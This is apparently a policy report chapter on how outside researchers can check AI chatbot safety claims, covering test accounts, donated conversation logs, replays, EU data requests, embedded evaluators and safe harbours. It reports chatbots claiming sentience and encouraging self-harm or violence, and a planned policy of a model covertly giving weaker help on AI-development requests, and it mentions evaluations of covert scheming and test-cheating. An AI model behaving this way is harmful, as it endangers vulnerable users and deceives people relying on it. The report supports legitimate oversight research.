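University researchers, journalists and campaign groups can't order a developer to hand over its records. They can use the chatbot themselves, collect conversations from people willing to share them, request data where a law allows it, or accept an invitation to work inside the company. Researchers can learn far more from legal requests and invitations than from a test account, but these routes give a regulator or the company more say over what they look at.

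### Test accounts

Anyone can open an account, give an age of 15 and see how the chatbot responds. This needs no cooperation from the company, and it tests the whole product, including the system prompt, filters and memory.

Test accounts work best for checking fixed rules, because a researcher can show that a rule has failed without statistics. Once SB 1119's default limits apply, for example, a child's account in California should stop after two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. If a test account set up as a child's still works in the third hour, the limit has failed.

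Replies are harder to test because they vary by chance. Suppose a team wants to know how the invented chatbot treats lonely teenagers. With help from teenagers and youth workers, it writes 40 scripts. It runs each script ten times from accounts that give an age of 15 and ten times from accounts that give an age of 30, and clinicians grade the conversations without knowing which age the account gave. If 5% of replies are poor in both groups, the protections for minors are making no visible difference. If an update then raises the number of poor teenage conversations from 20 in 400 to 40 in 400, chance alone would produce such a large change less than 1% of the time. (The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because ten runs of one script aren't ten independent conversations.)

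The team would learn how the chatbot responds to those scripts but, as with the developer's own tests, not how often real teenagers get poor replies. Sending ordinary messages instead would take a long time. GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, so at that rate the team would need about 9,300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The team would also learn nothing directly about harm, since no teenager would read the replies.

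A test account may also behave unlike a real user. Adults write most scripts, and they may get a 15-year-old's tone wrong. A new account lacks months of stored memories, and a scripted test can't reproduce harms such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. The developer's age estimate may treat the tester as an adult because of how she writes, whatever age she gave. Parents can use findings such as Common Sense Media's, that some protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers didn't work as intended, but these findings don't show how many teenagers the failures affected.

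### Donated conversations

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some had answered a public call for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

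The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 features to look for, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then labelled every message. Its labels matched the majority of human raters on 77.9% of 560 test labels. Because messages about suicide and violence are so serious, two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as showing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones.

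The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in 33.3% of cases. (One passage in the paper gives 17%, but that seems to be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

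These logs are strong evidence about behaviour, because they record real products replying to real people, but they don't show how common such conversations are. Suppose 19 users of the invented chatbot donated similar logs. The total number of users with such an experience would be 190 if one in ten came forward, or 19,000 if one in a thousand did, and the logs alone couldn't tell researchers which was right.

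The percentages calculated from these logs don't apply to other users. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so all 19 showed them because of how they were selected. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so a few people can dominate the totals.

One user in the study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and journalists' reporting corroborated events in some of the other logs. But the study has no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the harm. For example, the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but the researchers note that such messages could either prolong heavy use or result from it.

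Researchers could learn more by inviting a random sample of users to donate their data, because the sample would include people who came to no harm. Many users would refuse, and the most troubled might refuse most often. European privacy law helps because it entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so a company can't easily stop them from donating it.

### Replaying donated conversations on newer models

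Donated logs cover only the model that the donor used, which the company may have since replaced. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore replayed 589 excerpts from 18 donors on newer models and had another language model check each new reply for 16 behaviours. This required no help from the companies. OpenAI used a similar replay method to forecast the behaviour of its own models.

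In the original conversations, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief. GPT-5.4's rate was 15.6%, but this difference doesn't show that chatbots had become more than five times safer. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. They had expected a drop because they had chosen these excerpts for their harmful replies. A model's replies are partly random, so rerunning it on the excerpts where it did worst will usually produce better replies even if nobody has improved the model.

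A fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. The same effect could make any company's update look like an improvement if the company collected its worst conversations, released the update and reran them. A company that reports such a result should also rerun the conversations on the old version.

The improvement hasn't been steady. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3%. On a separate group of behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.6%. All these models now have successors, so outsiders would have to repeat the test every few months to keep up.

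Conversation length also mattered. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Like OpenAI's replays, though, these tests can't show how the user would have reacted to a different reply.

### Data requests under Article 40

Belli points out that researchers can study social media partly by collecting public posts, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest services, and the difference between them matters a great deal for ChatGPT.

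Under Article 40(12), researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data without formal vetting if it is already publicly accessible on the service's interface. Private chats aren't public, so researchers can learn little about emotional reliance this way. They might learn more about custom GPTs, the specialised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. A researcher could perhaps count how many are presented as therapists or romantic partners, but couldn't see what they tell people.

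Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks or whether the company's measures against those risks are adequate. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

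It isn't settled whether researchers can use the EU's Digital Services Act to study ordinary ChatGPT conversations, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If the designation covers only those queries, more than half of ChatGPT's use could be off limits to researchers, probably including most late-night conversations about loneliness. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the designation should be read more broadly, because ChatGPT meets the same need for information even when it doesn't search the web, and because it also acts as a hosting service by storing users' prompts and custom GPTs.

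Even under the broad reading, a regulator should hesitate to let researchers read private chats, and many questions can be answered without doing so. Researchers could ask for the share of teenagers who received flagged replies on five or more days in a month, before and after each update, along with the classifier's measured accuracy. Or they could send their own classifier to run on the company's computers and receive only the totals. The detectors that Akpinar and colleagues built would suit this well because they examine only the chatbot's replies. This is less intrusive than examining users' messages too, but some intrusion remains because a reply often repeats what the user has just confided.

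Researchers could use these requests to answer questions about frequency that they can't answer with test accounts or donated logs. They can't use them to study the invented chatbot, because it is too small for Article 40 to apply.

### Evaluators inside companies

Companies can also let outsiders see information they don't publish. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wants outsiders to see that information and report their conclusions.

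The team of six has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

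Those terms are good, but they don't cover everything METR publishes about Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later. METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it publicly disagreed with Anthropic by saying they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

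OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares their tasks with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Publishes its own findings; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
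| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type; a test of its monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes some findings |

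None of the four OpenAI projects is about harm to consumers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Transluce comes closest because it is checking tests for manipulation, but it will review OpenAI's tests rather than users' conversations. Anthropic's arrangement has a broader stated scope, but METR's November review was about AI systems speeding up AI research, which has little to do with harm to users such as lonely teenagers.

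The terms for publication also vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about them. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

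Critics think this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx's objection would matter even more in a study of consumer harm, because employees may know which complaints a team set aside.

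A company could use the same model for consumer harm. The invented developer might invite two child psychiatrists and a statistician for eight weeks, let them choose which conversations to sample, and promise not to veto their report. It would have to word the redaction rule carefully, because a narrow exception for customer data removes little from a report on AI research, but nearly all the evidence in a report on chatbot harm is customer data. The rule should let the developer remove identifying details but not counts or paraphrased examples.

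### Bans, silent changes, privacy and money

Companies that voluntarily give researchers access can end it at any time. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free academic access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow public posts.

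Chatbot researchers can lose access even more easily. An adult who poses as a 15-year-old may be breaking the terms of service, and an account that keeps sending messages about self-harm may trigger an automatic ban. If the company bans the accounts that send the most alarming messages, the remaining results will come from milder accounts and make the chatbot look safer than it is. Researchers should therefore report how many accounts they lost and when.

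If a company updates its chatbot without notice during a three-week test, researchers may not realise that their results cover two versions. They can partly guard against this by sending the same 50 messages every day. If the replies suddenly change in length or tone, the researchers should analyse the results from before and after that day separately.

Privacy rules protect donors but limit what other researchers can check. Donors' chats may also describe partners or children who never agreed to take part. For *DelusionEval*, software removed identifying details from the excerpts, and eight team members then searched for anything it had missed. The researchers judged that they couldn't do this reliably for longer histories, so they didn't release those histories. Yet some of the worst behaviour appeared when models were given the longer histories. A secure research centre could let others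 check the results without publishing the chats.

Funding is another obstacle, although a single round of tests can be fairly cheap. In the example with 800 test conversations, two clinicians each spending ten minutes on every conversation would need about 270 hours in total, which would cost roughly $40,000 at $150 an hour. Paying for another round after every major update is harder, because funders often prefer new studies to repeats of old ones.

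### Legal protection for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that a company won't ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues support a safe harbour for outside evaluators of AI, similar to the protection security researchers have.

OpenAI already allows some outside testing. It invites hackers "acting in good faith" to look for security flaws, and SecurityBrief reports that it has opened a separate public channel for safety failures linked to model behaviour and misuse. In November 2025, OpenAI also described the confidentiality and publication terms for the outside testers it works with. But harms such as a chatbot flattering a lonely man aren't security flaws. Although people can report problems through the public channel, its existence doesn't mean OpenAI has promised to protect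 those who look for them, so a researcher who poses as a distressed teenager can't safely assume that she is covered.

Companies reasonably worry that criminals might claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour should protect specific conduct rather than anyone who claims to do research. It would cover testers who use only their own accounts, leave other users' data alone, and don't publish dangerous instructions. A criminal who followed those rules could do little extra damage. The safe harbour shouldn't cover generating sexual images of children, whatever the purpose.

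The better objection is that fake users can interfere with help for real ones. The invented chatbot has about 750 suicidal users under 18 a week. If researchers ran 75 test accounts posing as suicidal teenagers, the developer's count would rise by 10%, and its staff might spend hours trying to help the fake users. The researchers could prevent some of this by keeping tests small and giving the developer a list of the accounts afterwards so it could correct its figures. An ethics committee could hold the list during the test and answer urgent enquiries.

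The developer shouldn't get the list of test accounts in advance, because it could then treat those accounts differently without the testers noticing. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had planned for Claude Fable 5 to recognise requests about developing advanced AI and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The policy didn't concern distressed users, but it shows why a tester can't assume she is getting the same chatbot as everyone else.

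Companies also want time to fix a fault before the public reads about it. Thirty days would usually be enough, with a shorter deadline if children are in immediate danger. The company should not be able to extend the deadline alone. With these conditions, there is a strong case for a safe harbour that protects tests researchers run on their own accounts. It shouldn't cover collecting other people's conversations without their consent, which is much harder to justify.

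### Which claims an outsider can check

The table shows how researchers with no special access to the company could apply these methods to claims the invented developer might make.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? | How, and what remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone can report a harm, even without an account" | Confirm | Submit a report; whether staff act on it remains unknown |
| "Accounts for under-18s stop after two hours a day" | Confirm for the accounts tested | Keep chatting; teenagers whom the developer takes for adults may have no limit |
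| "The chatbot never claims to be conscious" | Partly test | One clear example disproves it, but no number of clean tests can prove it |
| "The new version encourages reliance less than the old one" | Partly test | Replay the same conversations on both while the old version is still available; the rate in real use remains unknown |
| "We reversed the faulty update within a day" | Partly test | Daily test messages can date the change, but not when staff first noticed the fault |
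| "We recognise 90% of users under 18" | Partly test | Recruit real teenagers, with their parents' consent; those who hide their age may not join |
| "Using our chatbot makes people less lonely" | Partly test | Run a randomised trial; a small one will miss rare severe reactions |
| "Fewer than 1% of suicidal users get a poor reply" | Not test | This needs a random sample of real conversations |
| "Our reviewers read 500 random conversations a week" | Not test | An auditor could check the reviewers' notes |
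| "We have found no evidence of serious harm" | Not test | Donated logs can reveal harm, but not what the developer looked for or found |
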